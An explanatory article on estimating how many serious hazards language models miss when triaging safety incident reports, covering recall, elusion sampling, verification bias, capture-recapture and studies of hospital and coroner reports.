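# Measuring missed hazards when language models triage safety-critical incident reports

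## How safety reports are screened and what counts as a missed hazard

A safety report is a short written account of something that went wrong, nearly went wrong, or could go wrong at work. Nurses, mechanics, inspectors and plant operators write these reports, and specialists read them and decide what to do. Most describe small problems, but a few describe a hazard, meaning a condition or event that could cause serious harm if nobody acts on it. Triage is deciding which reports get expert attention and in what order.

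Triage is hard because there are so many reports. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) reports 829,300 patient safety events recorded in England between January and March 2026. About 1% of the incidents with a harm grade were severe or fatal. Some organisations now give the first reading to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can sort new text or answer questions about it. This clearly saves labour, but it is hard to find out how many serious hazards the model misses.

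### From the reporter to the specialist

Suppose a hospital nurse notices that a medicine was stored at the wrong temperature and does not give it. The nurse files a report with a harm grade and a free-text description. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* requires the grade to reflect actual harm, not potential harm, so the nurse grades this near miss "no harm". Local and national teams can use the grade to decide which reports to review first. If the fridge that held the medicine is still faulty and in use, only the free text will show this.

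*Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* (Chen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large Canadian health system screens its reports. Patient safety specialists read the reports and pass on those that look severe. A committee of clinicians, safety specialists and managers then decides how severe each one is. Between January 2017 and March 2025, the system collected 101,239 reports. The committee ruled on 2,675 of them and placed 1,037, or 1% of all reports, in the highest severity category.

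Forms and job titles differ in other industries, but reports follow much the same path, as two invented cases show. In an aircraft maintenance shop, a mechanic finds that a torque wrench is past its calibration date, fetches another and writes two lines about it. An analyst in the safety office has to realise that mechanics used the first wrench to tighten wheel nuts on several aircraft now in service, and ask engineering to recall those aircraft. On an offshore platform, a technician notes that a gas detector is out of action until a spare part arrives. A safety engineer onshore has to connect this with last week's note about the neighbouring detector, because with both out, a gas leak would not set off an alarm. Each note looks minor when read alone, as it would be if the software fed a model one report at a time.

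### Ordering, filtering and second reading

An organisation can use a model in this process in three ways. The mildest is to have it score each report so that staff can start with the highest scores. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model, to rank severe reports above mild ones. They tested it on a fifth of the reports, roughly 20,000. The first 100 places held 46% of the high-severity reports, and the first 200 held 77%. Whether anyone sees the remaining 23% depends on how far down the list staff read. In a busy month they may stop early every day, and the ranking then filters out reports even though nobody decided to use it that way.

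An outright filter sends reports that score above a fixed cut-off to a person and leaves the rest unread or until much later. This saves the most labour but carries the most risk, because a serious report below the cut-off has no other route to a specialist.

The model can also act as a second reader, with staff still reading every report and the model checking the same reports for hazards they missed. Children's Hospital Association's *Uncovering Patient Safety Trends with AI* (2025) describes a similar project, in which the hospital team planned to add AI-generated content to its daily safety reports. With two readers, a hazard is missed only if both miss it. If staff missed 20% of serious reports and the model missed 10%, and the two sets of misses were unrelated, both would miss only 2%. The misses are probably related, since a vague report is hard for anyone, so the true figure would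 lie between 2% and 10%, provided that staff keep reading as carefully as they did before the model was introduced.

Two kinds of model screen reports. One is a fairly small model that engineers fine-tune, or train further, on reports that experts have already labelled. Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*, fine-tuned BlueBERT, a model with about 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on reports from a radiation oncology department. Training took eight to ten minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Llama 3.1 8B is about seventy times larger but still small by current standards. Models fine-tuned this way give each report a score, and they learn from past decisions, including whatever habits of wording and grading the institution had.

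The other kind is a general model that works from written instructions. In *PSEBench*, Han, Young and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models the text of Minnesota's rules on 29 types of reportable hospital event and a description of a case. Each model had to answer "reportable", "non-reportable" or "uncertain", and cite the rule that applied. An organisation can change such a model's policy by editing the text. But because the model gives a verdict rather than a score, staff who want it to be more cautious must reword the instructions or ask for a numerical rating, and then check what the change did.

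### Counting the misses

Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 100 are truly serious, meaning that experts with the full facts would judge them so. The experts' judgement is the reference label for scoring the model. The model flags 500 reports for a person to review and sets aside the other 9,500.

| | Truly serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 410 | 500 |
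| Set aside | 10 | 9,490 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all reports that are truly serious. Here it is 100 in 10,000, or 1%, close to the English and Canadian figures. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of truly serious reports that the screen flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the share of truly serious reports that the screen doesn't flag, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged reports that are truly serious, here 90 of 500, or 18%, so reviewers see more than four false alarms for each real hazard.

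*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how lawyers measure searches through large document collections, defines recall as the fraction of relevant documents in the entire collection that the overall effort retrieves, so recall measures the combined work of people and software. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion, another term from document review, as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. In the running example, the elusion rate is 10 in 9,500, or about 0.1%.

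Accuracy, the share of all reports that the model sorts correctly, is close to useless here. The model in the example sorts 9,580 reports correctly, so it is 95.8% accurate. A screen that flagged nothing would miss every hazard but still be 99% accurate, because it would be right about the 9,900 reports that are not serious.

A low elusion rate can mislead in the same way. Only about 0.1% of the set-aside reports are serious, but they make up a tenth of all the serious reports. Multiplying the elusion rate by the 9,500 reports set aside gives the 10 missed reports, and dividing those by the 100 serious reports in all gives the miss rate of 10%. In practice, nobody knows how many serious reports were missed, or how many there are in all, without reading the set-aside reports or at least a sample of them.

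Precision also changes with prevalence, even when the model stays the same. The model above flags 90% of serious reports and about 4% of the rest. If 1,000 of the 10,000 reports were serious, it would flag 900 of those and about 370 others, and precision would rise from 18% to 71%. This matters when researchers test a model on reports that someone has already screened, because serious reports can be far more common among them. In the Canadian data, high-severity events made up 1% of everything staff submitted and 39% of the reports that reached the committee.

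The threshold is the score above which the model flags a report. Lowering it reduces missed hazards but gives reviewers more false alarms to read. Beidler and colleagues tested a model on 115 real reports from an international radiotherapy database, 39 of them high-severity. With the threshold set to flag 20% of reports, the model found 18 of the 39 (a recall of 46%) and raised 5 false alarms. With it set to flag half, the model found 31 (79%) and raised 27 false alarms. Some misses at the stricter setting were unavoidable because the model flagged only 23 reports, so even a perfect model would have reached a recall of only 59%.

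All of these figures depend on what an organisation calls serious, and definitions differ considerably. The Canadian committee's top category requires substantial harm to a patient, and near misses fall in a lower one. *Predicting clinically significant medication errors* (Wali, Alqurashi and colleagues, 2026), a study of 6,397 medication errors at a hospital in Makkah, counted every error that reached a patient as significant. Of the 227 errors that qualified, 201 had done no harm. The study's statistical model, which is not a language model, put 10.1% of reports in its high-risk group, and that group contained 62.6% of the significant errors. Because the definitions differ, that percentage is not directly comparable with the Canadian 77%.

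The nurse's spoiled medicine would not count as serious under either definition, because it never reached a patient. It may still be a hazard in the sense used here if the fridge keeps spoiling medicines. A model could therefore have perfect recall on labels of actual harm and still set aside every near miss. The labels have other weaknesses. Beidler and colleagues cite earlier work in which radiation oncology staff graded the severity of the same reports and reached only fair agreement, scoring 0.376 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues treated every report that specialists had not sent to the committee as not high-severity, so a hazard that the specialists overlooked cannot appear as a miss in their results.

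### Four places where a hazard can be lost

Some hazards are missed before any model runs because they were never reported. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, inspectors from the US health department identified harm among hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded each event. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of the 266 events were absent from those systems, and that the inspectors could not tell for another 16%. Severe events were no more likely to be recorded than temporary harm. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not thought of the event as harm.

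The review covers patients who left hospital in October 2018, and it covers harm that happened, not hazards in general. It also counts records from chart reviews and live patient monitoring, so the share of events that produced a written staff report is probably well below half. A regulator that screens reports sees only the events that hospitals pass on. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* identified 15 events that hospitals had recorded and were required to report to outside authorities, of which they reported 5.

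**Some reports omit the decisive fact.** One report in Beidler and colleagues' data describes a wrong headrest that left a patient badly positioned for one session of radiotherapy. Without the part of the body under treatment and the number of sessions planned, the researchers could not tell whether the report belonged in the low-severity or the high-severity group. The two lines about the torque wrench have the same defect because they do not mention the aircraft. Han and colleagues note that safety experts routinely fill such gaps from other sources, such as the patient's health record. More training on similar text will not supply the missing fact, so a model that has only the text must guess, request the missing fact, or abstain and pass the report to a person.

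Some hazards are **present in the text but set aside** by the model. Recall measures these misses, which are the 10 reports in the running example. Some occur because the model misjudges the report, and others because of how the text is processed. To save memory, Beidler and colleagues cut each report off at 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model would never have received a decisive sentence at the end of a longer report. About one in eight of the international reports exceeded that limit.

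**Flagged but dismissed by the reviewer.** In the running example, 410 of the 500 flags are false alarms, so a reviewer should dismiss most flags but can easily dismiss a real hazard along with them. Something similar happens without a model. Of 48 recorded harm events for which the US inspectors had enough information, hospitals had investigated 17. Hospitals said they had not investigated others because the harm was not preventable, they had already dealt with the cause, or the harm was a known complication. Some of those decisions may have been right.

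A rough calculation shows how the losses combine. Suppose staff report half of all serious events, so 200 events produce the 100 serious reports, and reviewers wrongly dismiss one true flag in ten. The model flags 90 of the reports and reviewers act on 81, so about 40% of the hazards get attention. Raising the model's recall from 90% to 99% would increase that share to about 45%. Persuading staff to report three quarters of serious events, with recall still at 90%, would increase it to about 61%.

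## How to estimate misses among reports nobody reads

In the running example, the organisation would know about the 90 serious reports that the model flagged, but not about the 10 among the 9,500 that nobody opened. To estimate recall, it has to estimate how many of the unopened reports are serious without reading them all.

### Why recall looks too good

If the organisation counts only the hazards that reviewers find among flagged reports, it divides 90 by 90 and gets a recall of 100%. A model that caught only 50 of the 100 hazards would also score 100%. This error is called verification bias, and it arises when reviewers check mainly the reports that the model has already flagged. Chance discoveries barely correct it. If a nurse happens to mention one missed hazard, measured recall falls only to 90 out of 91, or 99%.

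Medical screening has the same problem, since doctors rarely biopsy someone whose scan looks normal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have biopsies, which find cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have biopsies, which find cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. Dividing each cancer count by the share biopsied gives about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the corrected recall is 67 in 117, or 57%.

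When the checks find few misses, a single case can change corrected recall substantially. Corrected recall would be 77% with two cancers among the 40 normal scans and 87% with one. Cronin and Vickers also re-examined a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% recall after correction. One missed case would have lowered that to 70%.

The correction also assumes that doctors chose patients for biopsy on the scan result alone. Safety staff often open a set-aside report because something else worried them, and such reports are more likely than average to be serious. Extrapolating from them to all set-aside reports would overstate the number of misses, so the organisation has to randomly select the reports it checks.

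Researchers who screen scientific papers with language models face the same bias. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) compared people and models on 1,131 records. They could confirm that a paper belonged in the review only if an earlier screening had kept it and they had obtained the full text, so they call their results "operational recall". A later model run picked out 13 of the 209 records that no earlier screening had kept, and the researchers judged that two of the 13 had deserved a full reading.

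### Sampling the set-aside pile

The simplest remedy is to have experts read a random sample of the set-aside reports, which lawyers call an elusion sample. Suppose the experts read n reports and find no serious hazards. If a share p of the set-aside reports describes serious hazards, the chance of that result is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug regulators use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect not seen in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

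A clean sample of 300 therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the elusion rate at 1%, which allows for up to 95 missed hazards among 9,500 unread reports. With 90 hazards found, recall could be as low as 90 in 185, or 49%. The rule of three also ignores that each report read leaves one fewer unread. An exact calculation for a pile of fixed size (the finite-population correction) accounts for this and improves the bounds slightly, as the last two columns show.

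| Clean sample | Hidden hazards, rule of three | Recall at least | Hidden hazards, exact | Recall at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95 | 49% | 92 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 76% | 26 | 78% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 90% | 7 | 93% |

Finding no hazards in a small sample of unread reports is weak evidence that the model missed few, because this can easily happen even when it missed many. If the unread reports contain 10 hazards, a random sample of 300 will include none of them about 73% of the time. If they contain 50, which means true recall is only 64%, the sample will still include none one time in five.

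A sample of 3,000 would probably contain at least one of the 10 misses, and on average it would contain about three. If the organisation found three, it would correctly estimate that there were about 10 misses and that recall was 90%. But the pile could still plausibly hold as many as 22 misses, so the organisation could claim only that recall was at least about 80%.

Early legal practice settled on a sample of 2,399 documents, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* traces to a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. Two percentage points of 9,500 reports is 190, more than all the serious reports in the example. The margin is so wide because it assumes the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant. If a sample of that size contained no hazards, the rule of three would put the upper limit on hidden hazards at about 12.

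Passing a small test means little if the test was repeated until it passed. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes legal teams that sample the unread documents, resume the search if they find a relevant one, then sample again. This process tends to stop when the team draws a lucky sample. In the pile with 50 hidden hazards, one sample of 300 has a 20% chance of containing none of them. If the work between tests finds no more hazards, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five such samples will contain none.

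### What lawyers and systematic reviewers have learned

Lawyers have more experience with this problem than safety departments do, because a party to a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents from collections too large to read. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) identifies this kind of document review as the only area of legal AI with enough evidence on performance to support its users' legal duties. Courts sometimes order a party to check for missed documents. In a ruling published by FindLaw, a court ordered the company Deal Genius to sample the emails that its search terms had not matched.

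The same standards now extend to language models. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) describes a court treating LinkedIn's use of generative AI as another form of software-assisted review. According to the article, LinkedIn's sampling and validation made the review defensible, rather than the tool itself. The court also refused to let the other side audit the AI process, and Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* lists testing among the questions the court left open. A hospital can use the same kind of sampling, but it has no opposing party with a reason to look for what the review missed.

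Sampling only the unread reports misses any mistakes reviewers made on the reports they read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents reviewers accepted and those they rejected. In hazard screening, this would show whether the 90 confirmed hazards are real and whether reviewers wrongly dismissed any of the 410 apparent false alarms.

Even a well-designed test of legal document review gives a fairly wide range for recall. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, re-analysed a trial in which an expert read a random 1,000 of 45,004 documents and found 73 relevant. The generative AI tool had a recall of 87.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 77.9% to 94.2%. Where 1% of incident reports are serious, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 10 serious ones. If the model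 had flagged nine of them, the interval for its recall would run from about 56% to nearly 100%.

Systematic reviewers, who try to find every study on a question, often have software rank the papers and then decide when to stop reading. An organisation that ranks its incident reports faces the same decision. Some reviewers stop after a long run of irrelevant papers. Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, tested this and two other common rules in 35,000 simulated screenings and found none that reliably caught every relevant study. In one dataset, the run of irrelevant papers between two relevant ones could cover 61% of the collection. They also describe a real review in which the reviewers stopped after 100 irrelevant papers in a row and later found relevant studies among those they had excluded.

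Under another rule, readers estimate the total number of relevant documents from an initial random sample and stop when they have found that many. It worked reliably in only 2% of the simulations. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) shows why with an example of 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, and an initial sample of 1,000. Readers who aim for 95% recall fall short 48% of the time because the sample underestimates the total. In another 29% of cases, the estimate is so high that they read everything.

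Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose drawing at random from the unread documents once the ranked search slows down. After each draw, readers calculate the chance of seeing so few relevant documents if recall were still below the target, and they stop when that chance falls below 5%. In the running example, a sample of about 2,300 reports with no relevant ones among them would rule out a recall below 90%. Ruling out a recall below 95% would take about 4,300, nearly half the unread reports, because the sample would have to rule out as few as five missed reports. The method reliably reached its recall target on real reviews, but it saved only 17% of the reading on average.

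Many published reviews are less careful. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews that let software exclude papers no person had read. In 57 of them, the researchers did not say what rule they used to decide when to stop reading, and they discussed the bias this might cause in only seven.

Some stopping rules from this field should not be used for incident reports. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) describes rules that end the reading once the studies read so far settle whether a diagnostic test is accurate enough. These rules usually reached the same conclusion as a full reading, but with a recall between 18% and 42%. Such low recall can be reasonable when 10 studies measure the same thing, but finding a report about a faulty fridge does not make up for missing one about a gas detector.

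### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Most missed hazards probably score just below the threshold, so experts will find more of them by reading more reports there. They then have to correct for the uneven sampling. If a band of scores contains N reports, and experts read n of them at random and find k hazards, the band holds an estimated k × N/n hazards. Adding up the estimates for all the bands below the threshold gives the estimated number of misses.

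Suppose 500 of the set-aside reports score near the threshold and contain eight hazards, while the other 9,000 contain two. Experts read 250 reports from the upper band and 900 from the lower. They would find about four hazards in the upper band, where each represents two, while each hazard found in the lower band represents 10. About four times in five, they find none in the lower band, and the estimate is eight misses and a recall of 92%. If they find one, the estimate rises to 18 misses and a recall of 83%. Reading only the reports near the threshold would avoid this jump, but the experts would not see any hazard to which the model confidently gave a very low score.

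The gain can still be large. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared the two approaches on a language model that sorts paragraphs by topic. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the recall estimate was 0.034 with plain random sampling and 0.014 when 60 paragraphs were drawn from each of 10 score bands. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) used a similar method to estimate what a filter on Reddit had let through. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, adjust which items to check as each label comes in.

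Every report must have some chance of entering the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest adds a small constant to every item's sampling weight so that even items with very low scores can enter the daily sample. The organisation should also report a range for its estimate, but standard formulas can make that range too narrow. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found that ranges from a common method based on the bell curve often exclude the true recall. If a model gives only a verdict, staff need another score, such as one from an older model, to sort reports into bands.

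### Comparing two readers

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates misses from the overlap between two searches. A person reads the same reports as the model without seeing its answers. Let a be the number of serious reports that both find, b the number only the model finds, and c the number only the person finds. The estimated number that both missed is b × c/a. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses this formula to estimate unregistered deaths.

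The formula assumes that a report one reader misses is no harder than average for the other. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 serious reports and a person finds 80. If their misses are unrelated, they find 72 in common, the model alone finds 18, and the person alone finds 8. The formula gives 18 × 8/72 = 2, which is the number of reports that both miss.

Suppose that eight reports are so vague that both readers overlook them. The model still finds 90 and the person 80, but they have 78 in common, leaving 12 that only the model finds and 2 that only the person finds. The estimated number of reports missed by both drops to 12 × 2/78, or about 0.3, when the true number is 8. The organisation would put the model's recall at 97.5% instead of the true 90%.

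Figalová and colleagues' counts let us try the formula on real screening. GPT-5.4 screened the records twice with the same instructions, and a review lead and a team of assistants also screened them. The last column gives the number of eligible papers that both members of a pair are known to have missed. The true number may be higher, because nobody checked the records that every earlier screening had dropped.

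| Pair | Found by both | Found by one only | Estimated missed by both | Known missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 247 | 14 and 15 | 1 | 40 |
| Review lead and team | 212 | 50 and 48 | 11 | 6 |
| Review lead and GPT-5.4 | 216 | 46 and 45 | 10 | 9 |
| Team and GPT-5.4 | 225 | 35 and 36 | 6 | 20 |

Running the same model twice is nearly useless for this purpose. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Using different models helps only a little more. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are accurate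 or come from the same developer. A person is a better second reader, but the last row of the table shows that a person and a model can also overlook the same papers.

Counts from only two readers cannot show whether their misses are related, as *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes for registers of deaths at work. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three sources. A third reader helps little if the report omits the decisive fact. Reports that are hard for every reader push the estimate of misses down, so an organisation should treat it as a minimum.

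### Planted reports and later accidents

An organisation can also measure recall by slipping reports of known hazards into the stream and counting how many the model flags. Staff need to read far fewer reports this way, because they already know the answers for the planted ones. Lewis and colleagues calculated what recall such counts would support if the cases were a random sample of relevant documents. If the model flags 14 out of 14, recall is at least 81% with 95% confidence. If it flags 21 out of 22, recall is at least 80% at the same confidence level. By the same arithmetic, 29 out of 29 supports a recall of at least 90%, and 59 out of 59 supports at least 95%.

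These figures hold only if the planted cases resemble the real hazards, and they may not, because people who invent a case know what makes it dangerous and tend to write that down. If a model catches 99% of plainly worded hazards and 60% of vague ones, and half the real hazards are vague, its recall is about 80%. But if all 29 planted cases were plainly worded, the model would flag every one of them about three times in four, and so appear to have a recall of at least 90%.

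Waiting for accidents needs no extra reading, but it gives little information and gives it late. An accident that investigators trace to a set-aside report proves that the screen missed a hazard. If one missed hazard in 20 leads to such an accident within a year, the number of misses is roughly 20 times the number of these accidents. But with 10 misses a year, about 60% of years would pass without one, so a year without an accident is very weak evidence that the screen misses few hazards. The factor of 20 is also a guess, and the organisation cannot work it out from flagged hazards, because staff fix those before they cause harm.

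### When the experts are wrong

All of these methods rely on someone to decide which reports are serious. When only 1% of reports are serious, even a careful expert's labelling errors can badly distort the recall estimate. Suppose experts label all 10,000 reports, recognise all 100 serious ones, and wrongly call 1% of the other 9,900 serious, which adds 99 false hazards to the 100 real ones. The model flags 90 of the real hazards but only about four of the false ones, because it flags about 4% of harmless reports. Measured recall is therefore about 94 out of 199, or 47%, although true recall is 90%.

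The same 1% error rate distorts an elusion sample more. If an expert wrongly calls 1% of 3,000 set-aside reports serious, that adds about 30 false hazards to the three real ones. A second expert should re-read every report that the first calls serious, which here means only about 33 reports. This re-reading does not catch real hazards that the first expert passes over. If the people reading the sample miss a fifth of the real hazards, their estimate will average eight missed hazards when the true number is 10.

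Another language model can label the sample cheaply. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest, but they warn that false positives dominate the error when violations are rare. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its positives are false. The standard correction they describe gives the true rate as (measured rate − f)/(r − f), where r is the share of real violations that the labeller flags and f is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.

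At very low hazard rates, it is almost impossible to know f precisely enough for the correction to work. Suppose a labeller recognises every hazard in the set-aside pile and wrongly flags exactly 1% of the harmless reports, so f is 1%. Using 1.1% instead gives an estimate of less than one missed hazard, while using 0.9% gives about 20. A labelling model can help choose which reports experts read, but experts need to confirm the hazards that go into the count.

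Experts also disagree in good faith. In the trial that Cormack and Grossman re-analysed, junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the junior lawyers accepted. Counting only documents that the junior lawyers also accepted cut the AI tool's recall from 88% to 59.5%. When one expert judged the same documents twice, only 60% to 81% of those called relevant at least once were called relevant both times, depending on the category. Anyone who reports recall therefore needs to state who decided what was serious and by what definition.

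The count should also include reports that the model fails to classify, because dropping them from the test can hide the hardest cases. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) recommends sending such items to a person and counting them as flagged.

### When the reports or the model change

A recall estimate applies to one model and one kind of report, and either can change without warning. A hospital may add standard text to the top of its form and push the decisive sentence past the point where the software cuts reports off. A new infusion pump may fail in ways that no earlier report described. If staff learn that certain words trigger a review, they may start to use or avoid those words.

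Recall can depend on the software used, even when the model's name stays the same. Figalová and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 had a recall of 82.6% when it received the records in separate files and 66.8% when it received them all at once. They did not vary the file format alone, so other differences may have contributed. An organisation that adopts a newer model still needs to measure its misses. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tested eight newer models on an older benchmark and found only a small improvement. Performance differed more between review topics than between models, so a good result elsewhere is weak evidence of how a model will perform on an organisation's own reports.

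When a supplier offers a new version of the model, the organisation can run both versions on the same recent reports and have experts read those that only one version flags. Any difference in recall must come from these reports, but this comparison won't reveal hazards that both versions miss. Some differences will be noise. In a study by Figalová and colleagues, two identical runs disagreed on 94 of 1,131 records, and each found 14 or 15 eligible papers that the other missed. So a new version that catches 15 hazards the old one missed, but misses 14 the old one caught, may be no different overall.

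Random sampling should also continue between changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) advises checking a sample of decisions even when several models agree, to catch systematic errors caused by the instructions or the computing environment. Pinterest draws a new sample daily and alerts staff when the weekly figure changes by more than a set amount. Violations on a large platform are common enough for such a change to show up quickly, but serious incident reports are much rarer.

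In the running example, experts who read 60 random set-aside reports a week would read about 3,100 in a year. If all were harmless, they could say that recall was at least about 90%. If the model changed, they could not simply add the earlier readings to the new ones. After one month they would have read 260 reports from the new version. If all of those were harmless, they could say only that recall was at least about 45%, by the rule of three. After six months with no hazards found, that lower bound would rise to about 83%.

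How often to re-estimate misses therefore depends on how many reports experts can read, as well as on how much time has passed. An organisation that reads 60 reports a week and changes its model every three months will never have a precise estimate for the version it is using. It can read more reports after each change, keep each version longer, or send more reports to people until experts have checked enough of the new version's decisions.

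## Tests on real healthcare incident reports

Researchers have tested language models on real incident reports from hospitals in North America, Europe and Japan. Most studies measured whether a model could sort reports by topic or name the cause of an incident, but a model can do both well and still miss serious hazards. Two studies measured recall on severe reports. In a Canadian health system, a model found 77% of the severe reports by flagging 1% of all reports. On an international collection of radiotherapy reports, a model had to flag half the reports to find 79% of the severe ones.

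### Severe reports in a Canadian health system

In the test described earlier, Chen and colleagues had a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B rank a fifth of their 101,239 reports, and the first 200 included 77% of the severe ones. Staff also rate the severity of each report they file. When the researchers ranked the same reports by those ratings, the first 200 included only 21% of the severe ones.

A fifth of the 1,037 severe reports is about 207, so even a perfect ranking could have placed only 97% of those in the first 200. The model's first 200 held about 160 severe reports, which left out about 47. Chen and colleagues give no recall figure for longer lists, but they do report average precision, which is the mean of the precision at each place in the list where a severe report appears. The model scored 0.89, which it could hardly have reached with many severe reports thousands of places down. Staff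 who read 500 reports instead of 200 would therefore probably have found most of the 47.

The researchers also trained the same Llama to assign each report to a severity category, then ranked the reports by their probability of belonging in the top category. This version put 63% of the severe reports in the first 200 places. Someone reading the first 200 reports would find about 29 more severe ones with the version trained to put reports in order.

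The test reports came from the same eight years as the training reports, and the data contained no patient identifiers. Two reports about the same incident could therefore have ended up in different sets, one in training and one in testing, which would inflate the model's measured performance. But the researchers also trained the model on the oldest reports and tested it on the newest fifth, and the 200 top-ranked reports still included 81% of the severe ones.

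These figures are harder to apply to daily work. The health system received about 34 reports a day, so the top 1% would be one report every three days. Staff cannot wait for 20,000 reports to arrive before ranking them, so they would need a fixed threshold or a daily quota, neither of which Chen and colleagues tested.

The 77% also depends on the assumption that none of the reports that specialists did not escalate was severe. If one in 500 of those 98,564 reports was severe, there would be about 197 more severe reports, and if the model ranked all of those low, its recall would fall to about 65%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may have overlooked severe events, and that the model may have partly learned to copy their habits. Some of the 40 apparent false alarms among the 200 top-ranked reports may be severe reports that the specialists missed. The researchers suggest that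 future studies review a sample of the reports that specialists did not escalate, which would also reduce verification bias.

One test avoided the assumption by using only reports that the committee had judged. The 200 top-ranked reports included 83% of the severe ones, but the test had only about 535 reports, so those 200 were more than a third of the total.

### Reporters' own ratings

Ranking reports by the reporters' ratings put 21% of the severe ones in the first 200 places, compared with about 1% for a random order. The ratings added very little among the reports that reached the committee, which specialists had already picked out as worrying. There they put 41% of the severe reports in the first 200 places, compared with 37% for a random order.

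Reporters can also understate harm that they describe in the same report. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* examined 388 incidents that reporters had graded "no harm", all involving injectable medicines for symptoms at the end of life. In 107 of them, or 28%, the text described physical or psychological harm. Reporters had different ideas of what counts as harm, and some explained or justified the medication error. In the harmful cases, professionals and families disagreed more often about what care had been appropriate.

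Jedwab, Hoon and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Suitability of Low-Severity Rating Hospital Incident Reports for Machine Learning* that hospitals must investigate high-severity reports but seldom examine low-severity ones, which are the majority. A model that reads the text could be a large improvement for a hospital that relies on these severity ratings.

A hospital whose specialists already read every report needs to compare the model with the specialists instead. Chen and colleagues' data cannot support that comparison, because the researchers treat every report that the specialists passed over as not severe, which gives the specialists perfect recall by definition.

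### What a manual review missed

A study of coroners' reports gives some idea of how much human reviewers miss. Coroners in England and Wales issue Prevention of Future Deaths reports when an inquest reveals a danger that could cause more deaths. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reviewed these reports by hand and found 37 about child suicide published between January 2015 and November 2023. In *Automating Thematic Review of Prevention of Future Deaths Reports*, Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on all 4,249 reports published from July 2013 to November 2023. The run took just over eight minutes and flagged 72 reports as child suicides, 62 of them from the period the ONS had covered.

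Three clinicians then read the 72 flagged reports and 72 unflagged ones, without knowing which were which. After settling their own differences, they agreed with the model on 91% of the 144 reports, which leaves about 13 disagreements. Osian and colleagues do not say how many of these were false alarms or misses. The split cannot be worked out from their kappa of 0.82, which measures agreement beyond chance, because with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged reports, kappa depends only on the total number of disagreements.

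The manual review missed cases even under the least favourable split of the disagreements. If all 13 were false alarms from the ONS period, the model would still have found 49 real cases there, so the ONS would have missed at least 12, or about a quarter. If all 62 were real, it would have missed at least 25.

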